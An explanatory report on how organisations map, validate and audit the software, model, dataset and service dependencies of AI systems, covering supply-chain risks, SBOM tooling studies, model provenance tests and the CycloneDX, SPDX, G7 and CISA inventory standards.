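# Mapping, Validating and Auditing the Dependencies of AI Systems

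## What an AI system depends on and how a dependency can cause harm

A company that deploys an AI system usually writes only a few of its parts. The rest are code libraries, model files, datasets and online services that other people make or run, which engineers call dependencies. Mapping dependencies means finding them and recording how they connect. Validating them means checking each one before it goes into the system, and auditing them means comparing the record with what is in use and judging the risk. These practices come from ordinary software security, which has dealt with borrowed code for decades, and in AI they also cover dependencies that are not code, such as datasets.

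### The support assistant

A hypothetical company sells kitchen appliances and runs a chat assistant for its customers. When a customer asks about a dishwasher error code, the assistant searches the manuals, writes an answer and, if necessary, books a repair. The assistant has ten parts worth naming.

| Part | What it does | Who makes or runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Application code | Takes the customer's question and calls the other parts in order | The company's own team |
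| Gateway library | Routes each call to one model provider or another | An open-source project |
| Base model | Writes most of the answers; it is "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download its parameters | An AI developer |
| Adapter | A small add-on file that fine-tunes the base model to the company's products and tone | The team, using a public dataset of support conversations |
| Embedding model | Turns text into lists of numbers, so that software can find passages with similar meanings | A research group |
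| Document index | Holds the manuals in that numerical form for searching | The team, using the manufacturers' manuals |
| Hosted fallback model | Answers over the internet when the base model is overloaded | A commercial provider |
| Tool server | Offers actions the model can request, such as booking a repair | An outside repair firm |
| Container image | Bundles the application with its libraries and system files, so that it runs the same way on any machine | The team, on top of a chip maker's public image |
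| Security scanner | Searches the other parts for known problems during the build | A security company |

A dependency is anything that someone else makes or runs and that the team needs to build, train or operate its system. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, the current guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and 17 partner bodies, uses a narrower definition, in which one component depends on another if the first cannot operate without the second. The wider definition is more useful for security because the narrower one would leave out the scanner, which the assistant can run without. It would also leave out the dataset used to train the adapter, which never enters the running system, although a fault in it can persist in the adapter.

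Developers don't directly choose most of the dependencies in their systems. The gateway library needs other libraries, which need others in turn, and these dependencies of dependencies are called transitive. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), gives an example in its advisory on package managers, the tools that install libraries. A developer writes about ten lines of JavaScript to set up a web server and installs one package, express. Express has around 27 direct dependencies, some of which have their own, so the package manager installs 68 packages in total.

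The numbers are much larger for AI. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that covers everything from data collection to serving a model. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and tracing those dependencies' own dependencies leads to 11,508 packages. These add nearly four lines of code for every line in the chosen projects. No single support assistant would use all 48 projects, so the total overstates what one team faces. But it also leaves out the transitive dependencies of components written in C and C++, as well as graphics drivers and other software that the stack needs only at runtime.

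Models have descendants too, since developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an old one. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced a popular text classifier that a security database had flagged because loading its file can execute arbitrary code. The flag matters in practice only where somebody loads the file. The researchers found the classifier in 449 code repositories and 82 public applications. Another 24 models descended from it, some with the same unsafe file format. A team that used one of those 24 would have the flagged model as a transitive dependency, quite possibly without knowing it.

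### From source code to a running service

Three more terms are needed to follow what happens to these parts. An artifact is a stored file or set of files that goes into a build, such as a package, a container image, a model file or a dataset. A registry is a store from which people download artifacts by name, such as PyPI for Python packages or Hugging Face, which has more than two million models. A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. The common SHA-256 method always produces a 256-bit digest, whatever the file's size, and changing any bit of the file changes the digest.

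The team keeps the application code in a repository with a manifest, a text file that lists the packages the code needs, often with a range of acceptable versions for each. When a programmer submits a change, a server starts the build, the automated process that gathers the artifacts and turns them into something the team can deploy. During the build, a package manager reads the manifest, works out which versions are compatible and downloads them. It can also write a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package, including transitive ones, and in many ecosystems the digest as well. Fixing a dependency to an exact version is called pinning, and it stops a later build from silently picking up a different release.

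Some packages run scripts during installation, so outside code can execute on the build server before anyone has started the assistant. According to ENISA, the attackers who hijacked the JavaScript package ua-parser-js put their malicious code in its installation scripts.

The build server then fetches the base model and the embedding model, runs the scanner and the tests, packs the result into a container image and uploads it to the company's private registry. In the last step, deployment, production machines download the image and start it. The assistant connects to the fallback model and the tool server only at this point, and neither has passed through the build.

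Customers never interact with the scanner, and it is easy to forget when listing what the assistant depends on. But Cesarano and Monperrus point out that build systems hold the credentials for package registries, model registries and production machines, so a compromised scanner could do more damage than most of the parts it inspects.

### How a dependency does harm

The ways in which a dependency can hurt the system that uses it fall into six groups.

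- The dependency has a known flaw. Its authors made a mistake, someone published it, and the team still ships the faulty version; ENISA's example is node-serialize, a JavaScript package with a critical flaw in its latest release, which is eleven years old and still attracts downloads every week.
- An attacker slips malicious code into a trusted release, often after taking over a maintainer's account. In September 2025 this happened to 18 JavaScript packages with a combined 2.6 billion downloads a week, and in early 2026 to LiteLLM, a real gateway library.
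- A developer installs the wrong thing under a familiar name. An attacker may have published a look-alike, as with crossenv, which imitated the popular cross-env, or taken over a name that its first owner abandoned.
- Someone has poisoned a model or a dataset, which means altering it so that the finished system misbehaves. The nastiest variety in NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from agencies in eight countries, is the backdoor: the model performs normally until a hidden trigger appears in its input.
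- The supplier changes the dependency without telling anyone. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months.
- The licence or the origin is bad. A model's licence may forbid commercial use, or a dataset may contain material that is illegal to possess: in December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, an image dataset that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators.

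No single check can cover all of these. A scanner can find a known flaw by matching version numbers against public databases. A malicious release is most dangerous in the hours or days before anyone recognises it, when no database lists it. Poisoning may leave nothing that a scanner can match.

A match also does not always mean there is a problem. A package manager installs whole packages, but an application may call only a few functions in each, so ENISA distinguishes installed code from reachable code. If the gateway library has a flaw in a function that the assistant never calls, an attacker is less likely to be able to exploit it. ENISA does not call such code safe, because unusual configurations or crafted input can make it reachable in unexpected ways.

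### Where software inventories came from

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists what goes into a program and is named after the parts lists that manufacturers use. People began making these lists largely because of licences. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) dates the first standard format, SPDX, to 2011, when companies were building more and more of their products from other people's licensed modules. A second format, CycloneDX, followed in 2018 with security as its main purpose. The US government began convening industry experts on SBOMs the same year.

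This became policy only after an attack. In late 2020 it emerged that intruders had planted code in an update to Orion, a network-monitoring product from the company SolarWinds that many US federal agencies used. The company estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received the compromised update, according to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The intruders then exploited a smaller group of valuable targets, mainly for espionage. On 12 May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which his administration presented as a direct response to incidents such as this one, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Overhaul Software Supply Chain*. The order gave the Commerce Department 60 days to define what an SBOM should contain. The department then published *The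 Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021), which lists seven basic fields for each component, such as its supplier, name and version.

An inventory would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, though. The malicious code arrived in a genuine Orion update from SolarWinds itself, and a customer's inventory would have shown Orion as expected software.

The better argument for inventories is the severe flaw in Log4j that researchers disclosed in December 2021, seven months after the order. Log4j is an open-source logging library that, according to the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, developers had "integrated into millions of systems". Zhang and colleagues put the number of software projects with Log4j as a hidden dependency at more than 10 million. Many organisations could not tell whether they had it. Cybersecurity Dive, reporting on the board's review, said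 attackers exploited the flaw less than experts had predicted, but one federal department still spent 33,000 hours on its response. A good inventory shortens the part of such a response spent searching for affected software.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. CISA's 2026 text replaces one from 2021 that required only top-level dependencies. It says an SBOM should also include transitive dependencies, digests and licences. Both SBOM formats gained fields for models and datasets in 2023 and 2024. *Driving AI Transparency*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, recommends that policymakers encourage AI vendors to disclose the models, datasets, software and services inside their products in an AI bill of materials.

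### What AI adds

A patient programmer can work out what the gateway library will do by reading its source code, but nobody can work out what the base model will do by reading its billions of numbers. Cesarano and Monperrus base much of their analysis on this difference. They call scripts, configuration files and prompt templates symbolic artifacts, because a person can infer their behaviour by inspecting them. They call models and adapters trained artifacts, and inspection alone does not reveal how these behave. A matching digest for a trained artifact proves that the team has the same file the publisher released, but gives no evidence of what happened during training.

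The parts of an AI system also depend on each other in ways that no manifest records. The adapter works only with the exact base model on which the team trained it, and the document index works only with the embedding model that produced its numbers. If the team upgrades the embedding model but forgets to rebuild the index, the search returns less relevant passages and the base model writes fluent answers from them. A mismatch between ordinary libraries often produces an error message, but in this case the dashboards show no problem, and the team may learn of it only from customers.

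Dependencies can also change without a rebuild. The fallback provider can replace its model overnight, the repair firm can alter the tool server, and a manufacturer can revise a manual that the index picks up at its next refresh, all while the team's own code and container image stay identical. Cesarano and Monperrus stress that the team can roll back its own components but cannot restore a hosted model that the provider no longer serves.

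That last kind of dependence is on a company as much as on a file. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, 2026) describes AI as a network of organisations that supply one another with models, data, computing power and capital, and lists chokepoints and cascading failures among the reasons to map it. The support assistant could easily have a chokepoint too. If the fallback provider rents its machines from the same cloud company that hosts the assistant, a single outage takes down both the main model and its backup.

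### Before, during and after the build

Build-time validation checks dependencies during the build and can stop the build before the team deploys anything. ENISA divides a package's life into four stages: selecting it, integrating it, monitoring it and mitigating any problems. Build-time checks belong to the integration stage.

Before the build, the team decides whether it needs the gateway library at all, finds out who maintains it, and judges whether they fix flaws promptly. If the supplier is commercial, this is also the time to negotiate a contract. During the build, automated checks can answer narrower questions, such as whether the downloaded file's digest matches the one in the lockfile and whether this version has a known severe flaw. If a check fails, so does the build. If someone discovers a flaw in the library three weeks after deployment, no build may be running to detect it,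 and the team will learn of it only by monitoring security advisories and comparing them with its inventory.

NCSC-NZ gives corresponding advice for models, which is to validate them when they are retrieved and then keep monitoring their performance. The two steps are easy to tell apart for the base model, because the team can check its file, which stays the same until the team replaces it. The team has no file to check for the hosted fallback model. During a build, it can record the version the provider claims to be serving and send the model some test questions, but the results hold only until the provider changes the model.

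## Finding every dependency and drawing the graph

The support assistant's team can look for dependencies in the package lists, the source code, the finished container image, the descriptions that accompany models, and the running system's behavior. Each of these includes some dependencies that are missing from the others. Once the team combines the results in a graph, it can quickly work out which of its systems a compromised package would affect.

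### Manifests and lockfiles

The easiest method is to read the manifest and the lockfile in the code repository. A manifest often gives version ranges, so the lockfile is needed to see which version a given build installed. *PyPitfall* (2025) analysed 378,573 packages on PyPI and found 4,655 that require a known-vulnerable version of another package. Another 141,044 have ranges that allow such a version, and their manifests do not show whether a given build installed it.

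Most teams use a program that reads these files and writes an SBOM, but different programs can produce very different lists for the same project. In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran six of them on 3,287 popular repositories and compared the results pair by pair. The average agreement between two package lists was 7.84% for C and C++ projects, 12.77% for Java and 10.09% for Python. A year later they repeated the experiment with newer versions of the tools, and agreement was between 6.77% and 8.70%. The newer version of a tool agreed with its predecessor on only about half the packages, so a company that upgrades its scanner may see components appear and disappear even though the software hasn't changed.

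Some of this disagreement comes from labelling, because the researchers compared version numbers and identifiers as well as names. When they matched on names alone, agreement between one pair of tools on C and C++ projects rose from 2.7% to 76.2%. Agreement between most other pairs changed by only a few percentage points, so those tools really were listing different packages.

Wang and colleagues also checked the tools against 100 Python projects whose dependencies they had established separately. The best tool found 58.5% of the packages and produced usable output for only 36 of the projects. Syft, a popular open-source tool, found 12.4%. The causes were often mundane. Some projects list their packages in install.txt, while the tools look for requirements.txt. Nearly three quarters of the dependencies had no declared version. Only some of the tools follow transitive dependencies as well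 as direct ones.

Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, got a very different result by changing the input. They gave Syft and another scanner, Trivy, only lockfiles from Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects. The two tools produced identical lists for every project, and the lists matched the lockfiles completely. This shows that the tools can read a lockfile, but not whether the lockfile contains everything the software uses.

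Many projects have no lockfile, however, and creating one afterwards can be difficult. Zhou and colleagues succeeded for 96.4% of the Rust projects that lacked one but for only 19.1% of the Python projects. The Python rate was low mainly because they used only Poetry, even on projects set up for a different package manager. The assistant's team can avoid this problem by creating the lockfile with the package manager it already uses.

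Even with a lockfile, tools differ over which packages to include. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) created fresh lockfiles for 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects and measured what share of the listed packages each tool reported. The tool cdxgen reported about 99% in both languages. Syft reported 100% for Rust but 43.78% for JavaScript, and Trivy reported 83.85% for Rust and 32.71% for JavaScript. Syft and Trivy reported less for JavaScript mainly because its manifests separate the packages a program needs in production from those developers use for building and testing, and they leave out many of the development packages. In one project Syft listed all 2,249 production packages and none of the 4,930 development packages, but it listed both kinds in projects that used other package managers.

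When the researchers removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs. An empty SBOM is arguably worse than an error message, because a careless reader could conclude that the program has no dependencies.

The components listed also depend on the tool's vendor. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) compared GitHub's SBOM tool with Microsoft's and found that their lists for PHP projects overlapped by only 43.0%. Another 50.5% of the components appeared only in GitHub's list.

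### Models named in the source code

The assistant's lockfile lists the gateway library but not the base model, because the package manager doesn't install models. A line of code downloads the model instead, typically by calling a function such as `from_pretrained` with the model's name. A program can search the source code for these calls and collect the names.

*Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied 401 open-source projects that use pre-trained models. In 58.9% of them, the models' names appeared only in source code, and 21.2% listed all their models in documentation or configuration files. Only 12% fixed a model's version. The others could receive different weights under the same name if the publisher changed them.

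A model is easy to find by searching when its name is written directly in the loading call. *Exploring the Lifecycle and Maintenance Practices of Pre-Trained Models* (2025) distinguishes this static loading from dynamic loading, in which the program reads the name from a configuration file or an environment variable at run time. If the assistant's code picks its fallback model from an environment variable, the name may exist only in the production servers' settings. Yasmin and colleagues traced function calls up to six steps away from each loading call and still had to inspect unclear cases by hand.

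*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* goes further. The researchers replaced the name of each vulnerable model in the code with a marker and converted the code into a graph of how data and control move through it. This let them trace the marker back to where the name came from and forward to what the program did with the model.

### Inside the container image

The container image contains the results of the build, including system libraries that came with the chip maker's image and are not listed in any of the team's own manifests. Scanners mostly find these libraries by reading the operating system package manager's database of installed packages.

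Such packages are harder to name consistently than to find. *SBOMproof* (Bufalino, Blaise and colleagues, 2025) tested tools from Amazon, Docker, Google and others on the Linux distributions Debian and Alpine. The tools found roughly the same packages but wrote their identifiers in incompatible ways. When one vendor's tool searched another vendor's SBOM for vulnerabilities, it always found fewer than in its own vendor's SBOM, and in many combinations it found none. A team that makes its inventory with one tool and scans it with another should first test the pair on an image with known vulnerabilities.

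Files that someone copied into the image by hand are missing from the package database. *Software Dark Matter* (Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias, 2026) compared the files in popular Debian and Ubuntu images with package managers' records. Outside the base layer, every image had untracked files, with a median share of 21%. Most of the untracked files were harmless. Keeping only files that could influence the running program or that looked like keys and passwords left about 1% of files to review.

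Untracked files often come from a build instruction that copies a whole folder or runs an installer from the internet. In one popular image, copying a folder brought in a GitHub token that an attacker could have used to alter the project's source code. A later instruction deleted the token, but it could still be retrieved from an earlier layer of the image. Kawaguchi and colleagues, cited by Reddypalle and colleagues, found manually installed software in 51% of more than 3,500 images, and prominent SBOM tools missed between 30% and 70% of these installations. The assistant's model files are probably untracked too, since a script downloads them and the operating system's package manager has no record of them.

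Some Python packages also bundle compiled libraries written in C, but the lockfile lists only the outer package. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that only 1,878 of the 100,000 packages examined bundle such libraries, but that these packages affect 28% of PyPI through transitive dependencies.

Even a scanner that detects the bundled library and its version may misjudge whether the library is vulnerable. Linux distributions often fix a flaw in an old version without adopting the newer release, so one copy of libxml2 2.9.1 can be vulnerable while another is not. The researchers' tool hashes the part of the file that Python's packaging tools leave unchanged and looks up the hash in a database of files from past Linux releases. If there is no match, it assumes that the package's maintainers compiled the library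 themselves and reads the version directly from the library. The tool identified the exact origin of 94.9% of the libraries that had at least one known vulnerability.

### Where a model came from

To find a model's ancestors, the team can start with the model's page on Hugging Face, which has fields for the base model and the training datasets. A script reads these fields, then reads the fields of every model and dataset they name, and repeats this until it finds nothing new. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) used this method on 3,988 language models and collected 708 datasets.

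The method depends on publishers filling in the fields, and most leave them empty. For the 1,922,385 models in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), publishers list a base model for 29.6% and a dataset for 7.1%. Some of the models with no base model listed don't have one, because their developers trained them from scratch. But every trained model has training data, so dataset information is missing for about 93% of them.

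The free text on a model's page can fill some gaps. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) took models with known parents, ignored the structured fields and searched the text for model names. The names found included the correct parent in 54.3% of the test cases. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), developers who publish models and developers who reuse them agreed that the worst obstacles to tracing ancestry were undocumented base models and information scattered across registries.

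When the documentation fails, the team can test the model itself. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test that compares the weights of two models to check whether they were trained independently. Shuffling the units in a layer of a neural network doesn't change the network's behavior if the connections are adjusted to match. If two models were trained independently, one should resemble the other no more closely in its original order than in a shuffled one. A fine-tuned model largely keeps its parent's order, so it resembles the parent more closely before shuffling than after.

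If the team makes 99 shuffled copies and the models are independent, the original has only a 1 in 100 chance of being more similar to the suspected parent than every copy is. The researchers used tests of this kind to confirm that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B.

The team can't access a hosted model's weights, so it must rely on outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) infers that one model descends from another when their outputs are more similar than expected for unrelated models. This test can miss a heavily modified descendant, and it can wrongly link independent models that behave alike.

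*Witness Overlap* (2026) measured the error rates of an output-based test on 176 models. The test detected 146 of 160 true parent-child pairs and raised one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated pairs. At that rate, comparing a model with 10,000 candidates would produce about four false matches, although an estimate based on a single error is rough. The test is therefore better suited to checking a suspected parent than to searching an entire registry.

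*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) handles multiple candidates by returning a set of likely relatives that should include all the true ones at a chosen confidence level. When two of 50 candidates were true relatives, its sets achieved 96% coverage and contained 2.1 models on average.

### Watching the system run

Some dependencies appear only when the software is running. On Linux, a team can record every file that a build opens by using eBPF, a feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system's kernel. *Bomfather* (Srinivasan, Naveen and Naveen, 2025) used this method while building the compiler for the Go programming language. The build's configuration declared five dependencies, but the recording showed 26 shared libraries and 185,184 file accesses. Many of those accesses were to Go source files, so a log like this needs extensive sorting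 before a team can use it as a list of dependencies.

A record of outgoing connections in production can reveal hosted services. For the assistant, it would show the repair firm's tool server and any model the software downloads at startup. It would show the fallback model only if the base model was overloaded during the recording, so the team should trigger the fallback in a test. Even then, the address identifies the provider but may not reveal which model answered.

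*A Landscape Study of Open Source and Proprietary Tools* (2024) found few tools that automated this kind of inventory, and only one that could generate an SBOM from a running system.

### The graph and the affected set

The team can now combine its findings in a directed graph G = (V, E). V is the set of nodes, one for each system, package, model, dataset, service or tool. E is the set of edges, where an edge u → v means that u depends directly on v. A node for a package or file should stand for one exact version, ideally with its digest, because an attack usually affects particular releases.

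Suppose the company also runs a search tool for its repair staff, and the tool uses the same document index as the assistant. A simplified graph of both systems has 16 nodes and 19 edges.

| Node | Depends directly on |
|---|---|
| Support assistant | Container image, document index, fallback model, tool server |
| Container image | Application code, base model, adapter, embedding model, chip maker's image, security scanner |
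| Application code | Gateway library |
| Gateway library | HTTP library |
| Adapter | Base model, support conversations |
| Document index | Embedding model, manuals |
| Staff search tool | Document index, embedding model, security scanner |

The reachable set R(s) contains every node one can reach from a system s by following one or more arrows. For the support assistant, this set has 14 members, everything in the graph except the assistant itself and the staff search tool.

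After an attack, the team needs to ask the question in reverse. If S is the set of systems that the company runs, the affected set of a dependency x is

A(x) = {s ∈ S : x ∈ R(s)},

or in words, all the systems from which x is reachable. The team can compute it by following the arrows backwards:

1. Mark x and put it on a list.
2. Take a node off the list and look at every arrow that points to it. Mark the node at the other end of each arrow and add it to the list, unless it already has a mark.
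3. Repeat step 2 until the list is empty. The marked systems are the affected set.

Each node joins the list at most once, and the search checks each edge at most once. The running time is therefore proportional to the number of nodes plus the number of edges, or O(|V| + |E|). The marks also stop the search from looping forever when two packages depend on each other.

If someone discovers a backdoor in the embedding model, the search first marks the container image, the document index and the staff search tool, which all depend directly on the model. From the image and the index, it reaches the support assistant, so the staff search tool and the support assistant are both affected. The team can also see from the marks that it needs to rebuild the index and the image. If the problem is in the dataset of support conversations, the search goes through the adapter and the container image to the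 assistant, and the staff search tool is unaffected.

A missing edge can make the answer wrong without any warning. If nobody recorded which dataset the team used for the adapter, that dataset's affected set would be empty, as if nothing depended on it. Storing the evidence for each entry helps. For example, cdxgen gives a component a confidence score of 1.0 if it comes from a lockfile, 0.7 if it comes from a manifest and 0.25 if the tool guessed it from a filename. Prado and colleagues recommend that all SBOM tools record the origin of their entries in a standard way.

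### Why build tools belong in the graph

Two arrows point to the security scanner, so its affected set contains both of the company's systems. Without those arrows the set would be empty, even though a compromised scanner could harm both systems. Attackers have compromised a real scanner, Trivy.

Some researchers treat build and test tools in an SBOM as false positives because they are not part of the deployed application. Prado and colleagues disagree because attackers have already targeted development dependencies. They suggest keeping one SBOM for development and another for deployment.

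A graph can serve both purposes if the team labels each arrow with the stage at which the dependency matters, such as training, building or running. After an attack on a build tool, the team follows every arrow. To check whether the software customers use contains a flaw, the team can ignore arrows to tools that only ran during the build.

### The malicious mistralai release

On 11 May 2026, researchers at Aikido Security discovered an attack that had put malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages into public registries. One was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, Mistral's Python package for calling its models, although Mistral had never released that version. When a program on Linux imported the package, hidden code downloaded a file that stole passwords and access keys. The attackers named the file transformers.pyz, after a popular Hugging Face library.

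LiteLLM can route calls to Mistral's models, so its users had good reason to worry. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the project neither installs nor imports the mistralai package. It sends requests directly to Mistral's servers using httpx, a general-purpose HTTP library. In a dependency graph, LiteLLM would have one arrow to Mistral's hosted service and another to httpx, but none to mistralai. A graph that combined the service and the package into a single "Mistral" node would have caused a false alarm.

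The statement covers only LiteLLM, which advised users to check whether they had installed mistralai for their own code. If the assistant's gateway library were LiteLLM, the team would still need to start at mistralai 2.4.6 and follow the arrows backwards through all its systems. For builds that used lockfiles, those files would show whether version 2.4.6 was included. For a build that chose its versions from a range during the attack, the team would need that build's installation log or the image it produced. Running the build again would not help, because PyPI has since quarantined the mistralai project.

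## Writing the inventory: bills of materials for AI

Once the team knows what the assistant depends on, it has to record those dependencies in a format that other people's software can read. The gateway library and the system packages need only an ordinary SBOM, while the models, datasets and hosted services need an AI bill of materials. The CycloneDX and SPDX formats support both, but often only the company that trained a model knows what belongs in that model's entry.

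### An entry for the base model

Suppose a developer called Example Lab published the assistant's base model on Hugging Face. The team's entry might look like this, with invented values and shortened hashes.

| Information | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Name | examplelab/chat-8b | Lets people recognise the model |
| Producer | Example Lab | Shows who trained it and whom to contact about a flaw |
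| Supplier | Hugging Face | Shows where the team got it |
| Version | Commit 4be1d07… | Fixes one saved state of the model's repository |
| Identifier | pkg:huggingface/examplelab/chat-8b@4be1d07… | Lets software look the model up in other databases |
| Digest | SHA-256 9c41e2…, one for each weight file | Lets the team check that it still has the same file |
| Licence | Apache-2.0 | Shows that commercial use is allowed |
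| Parent model | examplelab/base-8b, commit 77a0c3… | Links the model to problems it may have inherited |
| Datasets | Fine-tuning: examplelab/chat-examples; pretraining: unknown | Links the model to poisoned or illegal data |
| Relationships | The container image includes it; the adapter depends on it | Gives the arrows for the dependency graph |

The entry follows the *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, the manual for CycloneDX's machine-learning support from OWASP, the software-security foundation that maintains the format. Publishers often don't number models the way they number software, so the guide uses the commit hash as the version. The field would also accept a branch name such as "main", but that wouldn't identify the team's weights because a branch points to a new commit after each upload.

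The digest is still necessary because the commit hash identifies a state of the Hugging Face repository. If the team copies the weights into its private registry, it can recompute the digest from the copy and compare it with the recorded one. One commit can also contain several versions of a model. OWASP gives the example of a repository with four copies of Qwen3-8B, each storing the parameters at a different precision, where the identifier must also include the filename.

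It is easy to record the parent model too vaguely. In one of the guide's own examples, the entry for a company's adaptation of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lists Meta's model as the ancestor but gives no commit. If Meta had replaced a faulty file, a reader couldn't tell whether the company had adapted the version with the old file or the new one.

In CycloneDX, the team can describe a dataset inside the model's entry, which suits private data or a small filtered sample, or give the dataset its own entry and refer to it. The public support conversations used to train the adapter should have their own entry. If another team in the company uses them later, both models will point to the same record, and a search for affected systems will find both.

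### CycloneDX and SPDX

CycloneDX has supported machine-learning models since version 1.5. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) makes version 1.7 a formal standard, which also covers services and hardware. A model's entry can include a model card, which describes in a structured format the model's task, architecture, datasets, test results, limitations and energy use. The model card format is somewhat dated. According to OWASP, its designers borrowed heavily from a Google toolkit because few other examples existed, and plan significant improvements.

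SPDX 3.0 groups its fields by subject into profiles. According to SPDX, the AI profile covers the type of model, its intended area of use, its limitations, its energy consumption and the industry standards it meets. The standards consortium OMG explains that a separate dataset profile holds names, versions, sources and licences.

The formats differ more in structure than in content. CycloneDX puts most information about a model in the model's own entry, with ancestors under "pedigree" and datasets under the model card. SPDX 3.0 treats each model, dataset and package as a separate element and connects them with relationship records, with types such as "trainedOn". This is close to the graph in the previous section, where each arrow could become one such record. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the release candidate has 76 relationship types, up from 59, and a new profile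 for services.

Both formats are still changing. SPDX 3.0 is at the draft stage of becoming an international standard (ISO, 2026). OWASP has announced CycloneDX 2.0 for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. The new version can record both what an AI agent is allowed to do and what it has been observed doing. Its documents will also give the evidence for each claim, the tool that produced it and the party making it.

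The choice of format shouldn't worry the assistant's team much. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used, machine-readable format, and names these two. The team will probably find CycloneDX easier, since two of the main generators for Hugging Face models produce files in it.

### The G7's minimum elements for AI

A format can have hundreds of fields, so a company has to decide which ones to fill in. On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a list of minimum elements for what it calls an "SBOM for AI". Agencies from all seven countries worked on it with the European Commission. The list has 50 elements in seven clusters, in addition to those that any SBOM should have.

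| Cluster | Elements | What it covers | Example from the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the inventory, when, with which tool and at what stage; how components relate | The team made it during the build |
| System-level properties | 9 | The system's name, version, components, data flows and intended use | Some customer questions go to the fallback provider |
| Models | 13 | Identity, producer, digest, architecture, training, licence, limitations and ancestry | The base model's entry |
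| Dataset properties | 10 | Identity, digest, origin, statistics, sensitivity and licence | Whether the support conversations contain personal data |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system; a link to a hardware inventory | The chip maker's image |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, security policy and known vulnerabilities | A filter for malicious instructions in customer messages |
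| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures | How often the assistant is unavailable |

This list's definition of a dependency relationship is wider than CISA's. It includes a component that is "largely derived" from another, so an inventory can record the link between a fine-tuned model and its parent even though the finished model runs without the parent's file. The list also allows for hosted models. The inventory's writer should mark a model's digest as unknown if they have no access to its file, as the team would for the fallback model.

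The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group states that the elements "are not mandatory" and create no requirements, standards or legislation. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French agency ANSSI, presents them as guidelines on what people can reasonably expect and says they will probably change as AI develops.

The group considered adding an element for a system's level of autonomy and decided against it. It accepted that this information could help people judge the damage from a compromise, but expected countries to handle autonomy differently, including through safety rules. The omission matters for the assistant because an attacker who controls its model can mislead customers, and can also send technicians to the wrong houses if the model books repairs without approval. The team can still record the level of autonomy in the autonomyType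 field of SPDX's AI profile.

### The general minimum elements

On 29 July 2026 CISA and its partners published the general list, which applies to all software, AI included. It has 17 data fields and six recommended practices. Nine fields describe the inventory itself, including its author, date and the tool that produced it. The other eight record each component's producer, name, version, identifiers, digest, digest algorithm, licence and dependency relationships. Ten of the 17 fields are new since 2021. The list has no extra fields for models or datasets and directs readers to the G7 document instead.

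One new field, the generation context, records whether the inventory dates from before, during or after the build. This is useful because an inventory made from a lockfile can differ for good reasons from one made from a finished container image, and a reader who doesn't know which they have may mistake the difference for an error.

Whoever writes an SBOM should now also state whether a missing value is unknown to them or withheld. In the base model's entry, Example Lab would mark its pretraining data as withheld, because it knows what it used, while the assistant's team would mark the same data as unknown.

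CISA also replaced an old clause about tolerating mistakes with one about accommodating updates. It explains that tools have improved enough that recipients "can expect SBOM data to be accurate". This seems too optimistic. The best tool that Wang and colleagues tested found only 58.5% of the packages in their Python projects. CISA wants recipients to be able to conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect them if the faulty component isn't on the list, but they can't reliably conclude that from an inventory with gaps that large.

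### What the law requires

From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to draw up a machine-readable SBOM that covers at least a product's top-level dependencies, which is less than CISA recommends. They don't have to publish it. Since 11 September 2026 they have also had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products, which is hard to do for components they don't know they have. If the kitchen company sells an internet-connected dishwasher, the dishwasher will need an SBOM. An assistant that runs only on the company's website probably won't, unless the dishwasher needs it to perform one of its functions.

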